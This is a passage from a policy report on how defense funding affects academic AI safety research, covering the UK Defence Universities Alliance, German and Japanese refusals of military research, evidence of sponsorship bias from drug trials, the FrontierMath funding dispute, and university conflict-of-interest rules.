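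Universities already had a financial reason to show interest. In February 2026, before the alliance existed, two ministers wrote to the regulator of English universities about £80 million for extra student places and facilities, mostly in computing and engineering, and suggested that it consider each bidder's engagement with the alliance (Smith and Pollard, 2026). The ministry is also working with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of civilian research, so that its funding does more to support defense aims. This could affect researchers who never apply for defense money, including those at universities outside the alliance.

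According to Musgrove (2026), in *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash*, UCL told student representatives that its application only described what it was already doing. That may be true, but the charter commits members to growth. A university could meet this commitment by hiring, without moving anyone off other work, but if its budget is flat, more defense research probably means less other work.

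The charter doesn't give the ministry a right to review papers, so a researcher's freedom to publish still depends on each project's contract. UCL said that membership would not override its ethical and security reviews. The charter mentions academic freedom only in a clause about foreign interference, and it contains no similar commitment about pressure from the British government.

The charter also contains no rule on protest. In March 2025, protests had already reportedly led the Royal Air Force and several defense companies to withdraw from university careers fairs, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Safety at university recruitment events under scrutiny*. In a presentation that year, an association of university security staff said its members had responded by monitoring social media and stationing officers near the targeted companies' stands, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK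 universities offered to monitor students’ social media for arms firms*. The alliance came later, so it can't have caused any of this, but universities that have promised to support these companies' attendance have another reason to police protests closely.

Universities can leave the alliance at any time without penalty. The ministry can end a university's membership over national security concerns or "behaviours against the aims of the DUA." The second ground is vague enough to cover criticism of military policy, though there's no sign the ministry intends to use it that way. An expelled university would lose little at the moment, but it would lose much more if the ministry introduced funding for members only.

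The alliance has met opposition on several campuses. *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that union branches at Cardiff and Swansea, the two Welsh members, passed motions against membership. Ten campaign groups endorsed the Stop the War Coalition's joint statement, *Condemning the Defence Universities Alliance*, which argues that the alliance will redirect research away from social and environmental problems and make universities dependent on military money. The ministry's aim to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security" supports the first charge. The charge of financial dependence is premature because membership currently brings no funding.

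For AI safety, the promise to publicize defense work may matter most. The University of Oxford's *Oxford joins new Defence Universities Alliance* (2026) lists AI assurance, which means showing that an AI system deserves trust, among the university's contributions to national resilience. Suppose an Oxford team finds that a military AI system is safe. Even if the team was free to reach the opposite conclusion, a skeptic can point out that its university, unlike one that merely holds defense grants, has promised to promote the importance of supporting defense.

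Membership could also make it harder to work with researchers abroad. Salmon suggests in *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business* that other countries, particularly China, may become less willing to collaborate with universities that are publicly part of Britain's defense establishment.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain also funds academic AI safety research through a civilian body, the AI Security Institute, which is part of the science and technology department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference.

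The new name came with closer ties to defense and intelligence bodies. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess the risks of the most advanced AI. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

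Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Its later grants suggest that the name change did not displace research on whether AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or very roughly £450,000 each. The institute also runs a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in any country, according to the institute's *Grants*. An earlier program paid for 20 projects on the risks of using AI in areas such as health care, finance and energy.

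Applicants to the Alignment Project sent in a short proposal. Those the institute shortlisted spent about four weeks improving it with one of the institute's researchers. A panel that excluded those researchers then assessed the full application, and the fund's other backers could each score it by their own criteria. The institute pays grants monthly for work already done and checks the final report against the agreed outcomes.

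The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks applicants how they will spread their findings but doesn't set out any publication terms. Successful applicants sign a separate funding agreement, which a lab would need to check for any right to review or delay papers.

The project lists no defense ministries or intelligence agencies among its backers, whereas such bodies make up most of AI Forge's sponsors. It does list OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Sending the money through a government fund puts some distance between the company and the researcher, but companies' say in scoring the applications reduces that distance.

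A British lab can get public money for AI safety without taking it from the military, although the institute awarding the money works closely with defense and intelligence bodies. That option may not always be available, because the Alignment Project is closed to applications and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. It did expect to offer other academic grants.

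### Germany's civilian clauses

Many German universities have a civilian clause, or *Zivilklausel*, which commits them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes. The University of Bremen adopted one of the first in 1986, and campaigners count roughly 70 universities and colleges with one.

The clauses vary in strength. Bremen's original resolution rejected any research with a military use or purpose. Under Tübingen's looser clause, from 2010, teaching and research should serve peaceful purposes. The Technical University of Darmstadt goes further than most by having a procedure for applying its clause. Researchers check their own projects, and an ethics committee can consider doubtful ones.

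Enforcement is usually weak. Few universities have penalties for breaking the clause, and a project's military purpose may not be obvious from its description. In 2013, German journalists reported that the Pentagon had funded work at more than 20 German universities and research institutes since 2000, reportedly including Bremen. Some of this was basic research that the universities could describe as civilian. A clause that bans military purposes therefore still leaves universities to decide whether such research is military, much the same problem that MIT's Pounds panel had with vertical-takeoff aircraft in 1969.

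The League of European Research Universities, in *Defence Research in European Universities*, argues that categorical bans become incoherent when the same AI research could serve civilian transport, health care robots and weapons guidance. It also doubts that restrictions based on the source of funding are principled, since a civilian agency might fund identical work. The overlap in uses is a strong objection to banning any research with a possible military use, but a weaker one to banning contracts to build part of a weapon, where the purpose is clear. The funder can also matter even when the work is identical, because sponsors choose later projects and may ask to see papers before publication.

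German states are responsible for universities, and Bremen requires its public universities to adopt civilian clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia introduced a requirement in 2014 and dropped it in 2019, though universities there could keep their own clauses.

Bavaria went much further with a law that took effect in August 2024. It forbids universities to limit their research to civilian uses, and allows Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Under the law, universities should also cooperate with the German armed forces, and must do so if the state government decides, at the military's request, that national security requires it. By most accounts no Bavarian university had a civilian clause at the time, so the ban was mainly preventive, and the power to require cooperation could matter more. Opponents, including the education union GEW, challenged the law in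 Bavaria's constitutional court in 2025.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 weakened support for the clauses at the national level. In 2024 the federal research ministry questioned whether Germany should keep military and civilian research so strictly apart. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research and to cooperation between civilian and military researchers. The federal government can't simply abolish the clauses, because universities are mainly a state matter. But it funds a lot of research and could make cooperation with the military more attractive without changing any university's rules.

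### The Science Council of Japan

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never do research for the purpose of war. Many of its members had seen how completely the wartime government had controlled science. In 1967, after news that the US Army had funded Japanese researchers and a physics conference in Japan, the council issued a second statement, which rejected research for military purposes.

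The question returned in 2015, when the Defense Ministry's procurement agency began offering grants for basic research that might have defense uses. The budget grew from 300 million yen that year to about 11 billion yen in 2017. In March 2017 the council responded with a third statement, which reaffirmed the first two. The council objected that the agency's officials managed the progress of the research and that the government could intervene too much. It asked universities to set up procedures for reviewing the technical and ethical side of any project that might have military uses, but it did not tell them to refuse every grant.

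The agency's figures show how applications changed:

| Fiscal year | All applications | From universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | 58 |
| 2016 | 44 | 23 |
| 2017 | 104 | 22 |
| 2018 | 73 | 12 |
| 2024 | 203 | 44 |
| 2025 | 340 | 123 |

The biggest early drop came in 2016, before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. Public debate about the new program may have contributed, and some applicants may have given up after failing in the first year. The 2017 figure is better evidence that universities were holding back. The budget grew roughly 18-fold from the previous year and total applications more than doubled, but university applications hardly changed. They fell by nearly half in 2018.

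In 2018, Hokkaido University also gave up the final year of a grant it already had, citing the council's statement. It had won the three-year grant in 2016 for research on reducing the friction between a ship's hull and the water. The work could have saved fuel on civilian ships. The agency's rules let researchers publish their results, so withdrawing did little for openness, but it ended the university's dependence on the Defense Ministry.

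The refusal has since weakened. Universities submitted more than twice as many applications in 2025 as in 2015. Tight university budgets and worries about China and North Korea probably contributed. The council also softened its position, though it did not withdraw the 2017 statement. In 2022 its president, Takaaki Kajita, wrote that research with both civilian and military uses was hard to separate from other research, and that institutions should manage the risks of each project.

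In 2020 the prime minister refused to appoint six scholars the council had nominated, which led to a long dispute over its independence. In 2025 parliament passed a law that would make the council a corporation legally separate from the government in October 2026. Supporters said this would make it more independent, but many scientists feared the opposite because the law gives outsiders a larger role in overseeing it.

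### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) opened an AI research center with Hanwha Systems, part of a corporate group that made weapons, including cluster munitions. A Korean newspaper reported that the center would develop AI for military weapons and join the global competition to build autonomous arms.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales in Australia, organized an open letter in response. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. They announced on April 4 that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or work with any part of the university. They would end the boycott if KAIST's president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control." They did not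 ask KAIST to close the center or end its partnership with Hanwha.

The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that KAIST had no intention of developing such weapons, and made the promise. The researchers called off the boycott on April 9, five days after announcing it.

KAIST kept the center. Its planned work included AI for command decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training systems, and object recognition and tracking. All of these could be used in weapons under human control, and object tracking could also be used in weapons without it. The promise therefore depended heavily on what "meaningful" control meant, which neither side defined in detail.

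There seems to be no public record of anyone independently checking whether KAIST kept its promise. The agreement didn't provide for inspections or annual reports, and outsiders would have found it hard to see inside a defense project, so the signatories might never have learned of a breach. If they had, they could have started another boycott, but many of them would have needed convincing again.

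### What the refusals achieved and cost

| Refusal | What it achieved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| German civilian clauses | Gave universities and staff grounds to reject or question military projects | Some lost partnerships, and uncertainty about research with both uses |
| Science Council of Japan | Probably helped to keep university applications low for several years, and prompted some universities to set up reviews | Lost grants, including for research that academics could publish |
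| KAIST boycott | A public promise on autonomous weapons within days | Very little, since collaborations soon resumed and the center stayed open |

KAIST answered the boycott quickly because the signatories asked for a specific promise that it could make without giving up much, and because a university that wants an international reputation needs foreign colleagues. A boycott over all defense funding would have been harder to organize and easier to resist. The signatories worked in many countries, and some of their universities took military money.

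The German and Japanese refusals lasted much longer because they were written into university rules or had the support of a respected national body. But both were still vulnerable to a change in public opinion about defense. Nobody has good figures on how many weapons projects the German clauses prevented, since a professor who expects a refusal may never propose the project. In Japan, application figures show that fewer university researchers sought the money, but the total amount of military research may not have fallen, because many companies and public research institutes still applied.

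### Whose freedom the rules protect

Critics usually object that these rules restrict individual researchers. A professor in Bremen who wants to help defend a democracy against invasion may be unable to do so at work because colleagues disagree, or because a committee adopted a rule 40 years ago. Terman raised the same objection to Stanford's ban on secret research. In Britain, UCL's provost, Michael Spence, argued for joining the alliance on the same grounds, saying that people who want to work on security should have the same opportunities as researchers in other fields.

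The objection has some legal force in Germany, whose constitution protects freedom of research. This is partly why many clauses are worded as general commitments rather than as orders for individual professors to stop. Lawyers disagree about how far a clause could bind a professor. In a 2009 opinion on a proposed clause at Karlsruhe, the legal scholar Erhard Denninger concluded that such a clause could be constitutional.

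Supporters of university bans on defense contracts reply that a ban can protect researchers from pressure they couldn't resist alone. The Science Council of Japan argued in 2017 that research needs to be independent of the government, and that military sponsors are especially likely to intervene in the direction of research and in access to the results. A professor who accepts a defense contract is also deciding for others in the lab. A doctoral student who objects can leave, but may lose three years of work and a reference. If the university refuses such contracts, the student doesn't have to make that choice.

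This reply is strongest when the sponsor sets the questions or can hold back papers, and weaker when a grant lets a professor choose a topic and publish freely, as the Japanese program largely did. Even then, a university could reasonably worry that a generous sponsor would gradually change what its departments study.

A university can also try to protect both choices. Durham University's *Defence statement* says academic freedom covers working with defense organizations, declining to take part, and publicly criticizing the university's activities. Durham belongs to the alliance, so a member can at least put the right to refuse in writing. For that right to be useful to a postdoctoral researcher paid from a defense project, the university would have to find them another project and pay them in the meantime.

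Bavaria's law also has mixed effects on freedom. It frees professors from a restriction their university might impose, but it also stops the university's members from choosing that restriction together. The state can also require the university to cooperate with the military, whatever its professors prefer.

None of the refusals targeted AI safety research. The KAIST boycott came closest because it concerned human control of AI, but its signatories wanted to prevent a kind of weapon and did not object to research on making AI reliable. The German clauses and Japanese statements cover military purposes in general, and their main texts from before 2018 do not treat AI separately.

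Civilian clauses could still affect a safety lab. Suppose the German armed forces ask a university team to find out how often an AI system mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. A strict civilian clause would probably rule this out, because the system is military and a better version would make the armed forces more effective. The university would avoid helping to build a weapon, and its researchers would keep some credibility as outside critics. But the armed forces might then rely on the manufacturer's own tests, and people near the vehicles could be worse off if those tests missed something.

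The same team could test similar civilian software without the military's money or permission, and publish the results. Those tests would reveal general weaknesses, such as poor performance in fog, but probably not how the military version behaves with its own sensors and data, which outsiders usually can't get.

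## What sponsorship does to test results

Since the mid-1990s, medical researchers have measured how sponsorship affects results by comparing drug trials with different sponsors. There seems to be no comparable study of AI evaluations or military-funded research, so the best evidence on independence of judgment comes from medicine.

### Drug trials

In 2017, Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared studies sponsored by drug or medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

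The table shows how often company-sponsored studies had each outcome compared with other studies. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Outcome | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favorable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favorable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
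| Conclusion that agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, the first ratio implies that about 64 out of 100 company trials would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to mean much.

The reviewers also checked whether the company studies were worse by the usual standards, such as how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they lost track of any. They found no difference on most of these measures, and the company studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that company sponsorship biases results in ways that standard checklists miss.

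A more innocent explanation for part of the gap is that companies may pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, and they may often be right. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies matched their own results less often.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 company-sponsored trials. The results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies funded alone and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Both figures may be high partly because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a drug that works.

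### How bias gets in without fraud

These gaps can arise without anyone falsifying data. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the Cochrane reviewers thought sponsors could influence a study at any stage, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions.

A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a strong one. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 head-to-head trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. The conclusions favored the test drug in 49% of the trials and the comparison drug in 15%. An AI evaluator could similarly compare a new model with last year's version of its competitor, or give one model more computing time than the other.

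The choice of outcome also matters. All but three of the statin trials measured only stand-ins, such as cholesterol levels, rather than outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. Stand-ins are often reasonable, because waiting for heart attacks takes years. An evaluation of a targeting aid could likewise report its average accuracy on test images rather than how often it mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, which matters more to people near the target.

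Finally, researchers and sponsors choose what to publish. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* notes that internal company documents, made public through lawsuits, revealed selective reporting of favorable results. AI evaluators may have even more opportunity to report selectively than drug researchers. A drug trial takes years, but a lab can reword and rerun a test of a language model in an afternoon, then write up the version that gave the clearest answer, and it may sincerely think it was fixing a badly worded test.

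Outsiders often can't tell how much the sponsor was involved. Of the 95 statin trials with declared company funding, only 20 included a description of the company's role. In 19 of those, the company had supplied the drug, analyzed data or helped with the paper.

### Sponsors who suppress findings

Sponsors sometimes interfere more openly. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had tested ways of improving diet, exercise or sexual health, or of reducing smoking, drinking or drug use. They contacted researchers from 208 published trials, and 104 replied. The survey covered seven kinds of interference, including pressure to change conclusions and delays until after an election. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18%) reported at least one kind during the trial. The most common, reported by 9%, was a sponsor's reluctance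 to publish results it considered unfavorable.

Government sponsors accounted for most of the cases of interference. Researchers reported interference in 28% of trials funded by non-research government agencies, such as health departments and local councils. The rate was 19% for government research agencies and zero for companies and charities. These groups were small, so the differences could easily be due to chance. Given the evidence from drug trials, the zero for companies doesn't show that they don't interfere.

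The overall rate is also uncertain. It would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. The survey also missed any trial whose sponsor had stopped publication completely.

Earlier surveys found broadly similar rates, though they covered several years instead of a single trial. McCrabb and colleagues cite one in which 21% of Australian public health researchers said a government sponsor had suppressed their work at least once in five and a half years. In another, of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of government employees and 30% of company employees reported suppression, compared with 5% of university employees. This supports the idea that a university job protects researchers, although much of the suppression in that survey concerned internal communication and talking to the media.

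None of these surveys covered defense research, but a health department that runs an anti-smoking program is in much the same position as a Pentagon office that has bought an AI system. Both have to answer for a program that research may show to be a failure. According to an inquiry led by a former judge, Britain's health department deliberately delayed key findings, and Parliament made a decision on minimum alcohol prices without them.

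### Do readers discount sponsored research?

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues tested how funding affects doctors' judgment of drug trials. They had 269 American internists read summaries of three trials of invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigor and whether its summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or no one as the funder. According to a summary by NEJM, the journal that published the experiment, the doctors noticed the differences in rigor, but they also had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials.

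A good trial therefore lost some influence because of who paid for it. The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the funding itself, because the summaries of company-funded trials also disclosed the lead author's financial ties to the company.

Other experiments found a smaller effect. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* found that Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented drug about equally credible whether or not they learned that a company had paid for it. They were more skeptical when the trial reported that the drug worked. A similar experiment with general practitioners found no evidence that disclosing funding had a large effect on their confidence.

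Members of the public may care more. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, people thought research was less legitimate if the food company Kellogg's was one of the partners, because they considered the partnership less fair. Adding the Union of Concerned Scientists, which MIT professors helped start during the Vietnam War, had the opposite effect. People saw no results in either case, so they were reacting only to the partners.

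None of these experiments used the military as a sponsor, and no published experiment seems to. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving people the same AI evaluation and varying whether the Pentagon, an AI company or the NSF had paid for it.

The closest evidence is a survey reported in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025), which asked people how much priority scientists should give to four goals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Defense and military technology came last, with an average of 3.10, compared with 4.49 for public health. People who thought scientists focused too much on defense also trusted scientists less. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust scientists may be quicker to assume that they work on weapons. Ratings for defense ranged from 1.88 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic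 of Congo, so the same defense grant could damage a lab's credibility more in some countries than in others.

### Trust in the military on AI

In a 2020 survey, Americans trusted the military and university researchers more than any other groups to develop AI, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). At that time, they might have especially trusted a university lab funded by the Pentagon.

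The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 41% in 2026, according to *America's trust in its military at 8-year low, survey shows* (Seck, 2026). In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), 75% said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, with almost no difference between the parties.

Democrats and Republicans disagree about who should set limits on the military's use of AI. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, YouGov (2026) found that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them however it wants. Democrats favored letting the companies set restrictions by 64% to 10%, and Republicans opposed it by 47% to 24%. Pentagon money might therefore lower a lab's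 credibility with Democratic readers and raise it with Republican ones.

Company money may not avoid the problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards.

AI researchers have been warier of the military than the public has been. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, found low trust in national militaries. Most respondents opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to military logistics. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes another survey of AI practitioners, which found that those who had worked with the Pentagon viewed it much more favorably.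 They may have learned that the work was better than its reputation, or they may have taken it because they already approved.

Companies seem even more comfortable. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), nearly 65% of participants from commercial AI firms were comfortable with the Pentagon using AI for lethal purposes, and 11% were not. The cost and difficulty of carrying out defense contracts influenced whether firms sought them more than ethical worries did. The surveys of researchers date from 2021 or earlier, before language models became widespread and before the disputes of 2026, so researchers' views may have changed a lot since.

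### What studies of AI funding have measured

Studies of AI research have mostly counted financial ties without testing their effects. One in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing has a conflict of interest, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which takes no position on whether this does any harm. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. It examined how often other researchers cite these papers, but not whether their findings favor the companies.

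Researchers do not always declare their ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose the company affiliations of five of its 17 authors. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies that regulation might affect.

An AI version of the Cochrane review would need many evaluations of the same models by teams with different sponsors. This would be hard at present, because companies change their models every few months and there are few standard safety tests. A difference between two evaluations might come from the sponsor, but also from the model version, the wording of the test or how much computing each team could afford.

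### The FrontierMath benchmark

One AI evaluation led to a public dispute over its funding. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization, announced in November 2024. Epoch said that earlier models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

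Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore test its own models on the problems whenever it liked, while its competitors could not.

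Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. But by Epoch's account, the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Many of them didn't know, and some might have refused to take part if they had, since they were helping a company measure its progress and perhaps speed it up.

The 50 problems were meant to let Epoch check OpenAI's scores independently, but Epoch was still finalizing the set a month after the o3 announcement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure but Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train its models on the problems.

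Nobody has shown that the 25% score was wrong. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. That version differed from the one in the announcement, and Epoch used a different selection of problems and probably less computing power, so both scores could be accurate. Models have since scored far above 25%.

Epoch apologized and contacted the mathematicians individually. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work, and to disclose both publicly and proactively. It continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned another set of harder problems.

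The secrecy probably damaged Epoch's credibility more than the money did. If Epoch had named OpenAI in November, some people would have discounted the benchmark a little, but the mathematicians would have had no reason to feel misled. A university lab could easily end up in a similar position with a defense sponsor. An agency might own the test cases for a military AI system and share them with the company that built it, which needs them to fix the faults. A later score on the same cases would then be a weaker measure of how the system handles new ones.

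### A seller's incentives and a user's

Drug companies sell the drugs they test, so they have a simple interest in favorable results. The Pentagon mostly buys AI systems, and different parts of it want different things from an evaluation.

| Sponsor | What it stands to lose | Likely pull on an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the system | Sales and reputation | Toward a favorable result |
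| Military unit that will use it | Lives and missions | Toward finding failures, then keeping them from an enemy |
| Program office that bought it | Its budget and its record of good decisions | Toward a favorable result |
| Research agency | Support for its research program | Toward a serious problem that more research could solve |

The best argument against applying the Cochrane findings directly to defense money is that military units have an interest in finding faults in the systems they use. Patients have a similar interest in finding faults in drugs, but they don't usually pay for the trials. If these units controlled the Pentagon's evaluation money, military sponsorship might make researchers stricter than a company would like.

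The people who will use a system often don't control its testing. The program office buying it has to justify the purchase to senior officials and Congress, and a bad result can cost the office money and delay the system by years. Congress recognized this conflict in 1983, when it created a separate Pentagon office to oversee realistic testing of weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office to cut its staff by about half. The smaller office can check fewer systems, which leaves program offices with more influence over their own test results.

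Government sponsors may also want an unfavorable result. American officials who hope to discourage the use of Chinese AI models, for example, have reason to welcome an evaluation that finds serious faults in them. The faults may well be real, but a researcher whose next grant depends on those officials has little incentive to look for an explanation that makes the models look better.

Sponsors also differ in how closely they control the work. Drug companies often design the trials they fund, supply the drug and analyze the data. An officer who manages a Pentagon grant normally does none of this, so sponsorship probably affects a professor's results less than it affects company drug trials. A contract to test a particular system is more like a company drug trial, especially if the program office picks the test cases and provides the only access to the system.

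The evidence from medicine is least useful for judging an evaluator whose own lab takes no Pentagon money but whose university takes a lot. The Cochrane review compared studies by who had paid for each one, and did not look at who had paid for the rest of the university. Administrators could still put pressure on the evaluator, but nobody has measured how often they do or whether it changes results.

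## What conflict-of-interest rules and contract terms can protect

American universities have offices that try to keep money from biasing research. Their rules cover a professor's stock in a drug company, but normally not the university's dependence on Pentagon money. Protection against that dependence has to come mostly from the terms of the contract and from how the university organizes the work.

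### The federal rule on private interests

The most detailed American rule applies to research that the Public Health Service pays for, including through the NIH. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), everyone responsible for the design, conduct or reporting of a project must tell the university about significant financial interests related to their university work. These include:

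- More than $5,000 from a publicly traded company, counting the past year's pay and the current value of any stock.
- More than $5,000 in a year's pay from an organization that isn't publicly traded, or any ownership stake in it.
- Income from patents, copyrights and similar rights.

Researchers must disclose their interests, including those of a spouse or dependent child, by the time they apply for the funding. They must update the disclosure every year and report any new interest within 30 days.

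A university official then decides whether the interest could "directly and significantly affect" the research. If it could, the university needs a management plan before it spends any of the grant. The plan might require the researcher to disclose the interest in papers, sell the stock or leave part of the work to someone else. The university can also appoint an independent monitor with the power to protect the research from bias.

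The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How NIH Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest* found that universities frequently relied on disclosure, the mildest of these measures. Disclosure alerts readers to the conflict but doesn't change the research. Some measures didn't address the conflict at all, such as having researchers certify that their main commitment was to the university.

The rule doesn't apply directly to Pentagon grants, but many universities have extended it to them. The GAO's *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* found in the early 2000s that 58.5% of 171 institutions had policies consistent with the NIH rules for all their federal research. The NSF has its own policy, with less oversight. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Oversight of Grantee Institutions' Conflicts of Interest* (2011) reported that the NSF received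 no reports of conflicts from universities between April 2007 and March 2010. The universities may have handled their conflicts properly, but the NSF had little way of knowing.

Even a university that applies the health rule to everything will normally find no conflict in a defense grant, because the grant goes to the university and the rule exempts the salary the university pays the professor. The rule also exempts pay from government agencies for lectures or service on advisory committees. A professor whose lab runs entirely on Pentagon grants, and who earned $6,000 on a Pentagon advisory committee, could therefore truthfully report no significant interests. The same professor would have to disclose $6,000 earned as a consultant to an AI company before evaluating that company's model.

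The exemptions are reasonable for most government research, because an agency that funds basic science doesn't make money from the results. They make less sense when the agency has bought the system the professor is testing.

The Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, has a somewhat broader rule. According to the University of Oregon's *Management Plans Under the FCOI Policy*, the department also requires universities to manage apparent conflicts, meaning those a reasonable outsider might see even if no conflict exists. This rule comes closer to protecting credibility, though it still seems to be mainly about researchers' own interests.

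### When the university has the conflict

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The university and some of its officials had financial interests in the company that developed the treatment, and the company helped fund the institute that ran the trial. A rule about researchers' private interests would have covered the institute's director, who had founded the company, but not the university's stake.

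The Association of American Universities' *Report on Individual and Institutional Financial Conflict of Interest* (2001) recommended that universities always disclose such conflicts, manage most of them and prohibit the conflicting activity when necessary. It also recommended that different people make the financial and research decisions. A review group could include professors, members of the public or officials from another university.

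In 2008 the Association of American Universities and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) issued stricter guidance for research on people. Under that guidance, a university with a conflict of interest in a study should presume against doing it unless someone makes a compelling case for an exception.

In *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, a committee of the National Academies' Institute of Medicine doubted that administrators could judge their own university's conflicts, since their reputations may depend on bringing in money. At Emory University, the head of psychiatry failed to disclose large payments from drug companies. He also pointed out to a university official that his ties to these companies attracted funding for the university, which gave it a reason not to examine those ties closely.

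The Institute of Medicine recommended a committee of the university's governing board, with at least one outside member and a public annual report. The institute acknowledged that nobody inside a university could be fully independent. At Michigan, for example, a committee of regents would have trouble persuading anyone that it could judge the Los Alamos partnership neutrally, since the regents approved the new computing center.

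The guidance on institutional conflicts of interest mostly doesn't cover government sponsors. The Association of American Universities defines such a conflict in terms of ties to "a company" with an interest in a professor's research. The one relevant exception to this focus on companies concerns university leaders who sit on the boards of government agencies that fund the university. The Institute of Medicine's definition covers any financial interest of the university that could unduly influence its decisions, which is broad enough to include Pentagon money. But the Institute was writing about industry, and all its examples involve companies.

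Many institutions had no policy on their own financial conflicts of interest, even for company money. In a 2006 survey, 38% of the American medical schools that responded had a policy covering the school's own financial interests. In a later survey by the health department's inspector general, 70 of 156 NIH grantees (45%) had written policies, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG* (2011). The inspector general recommended that the NIH require such policies. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees* lists that recommendation as closed without action in April 2024.

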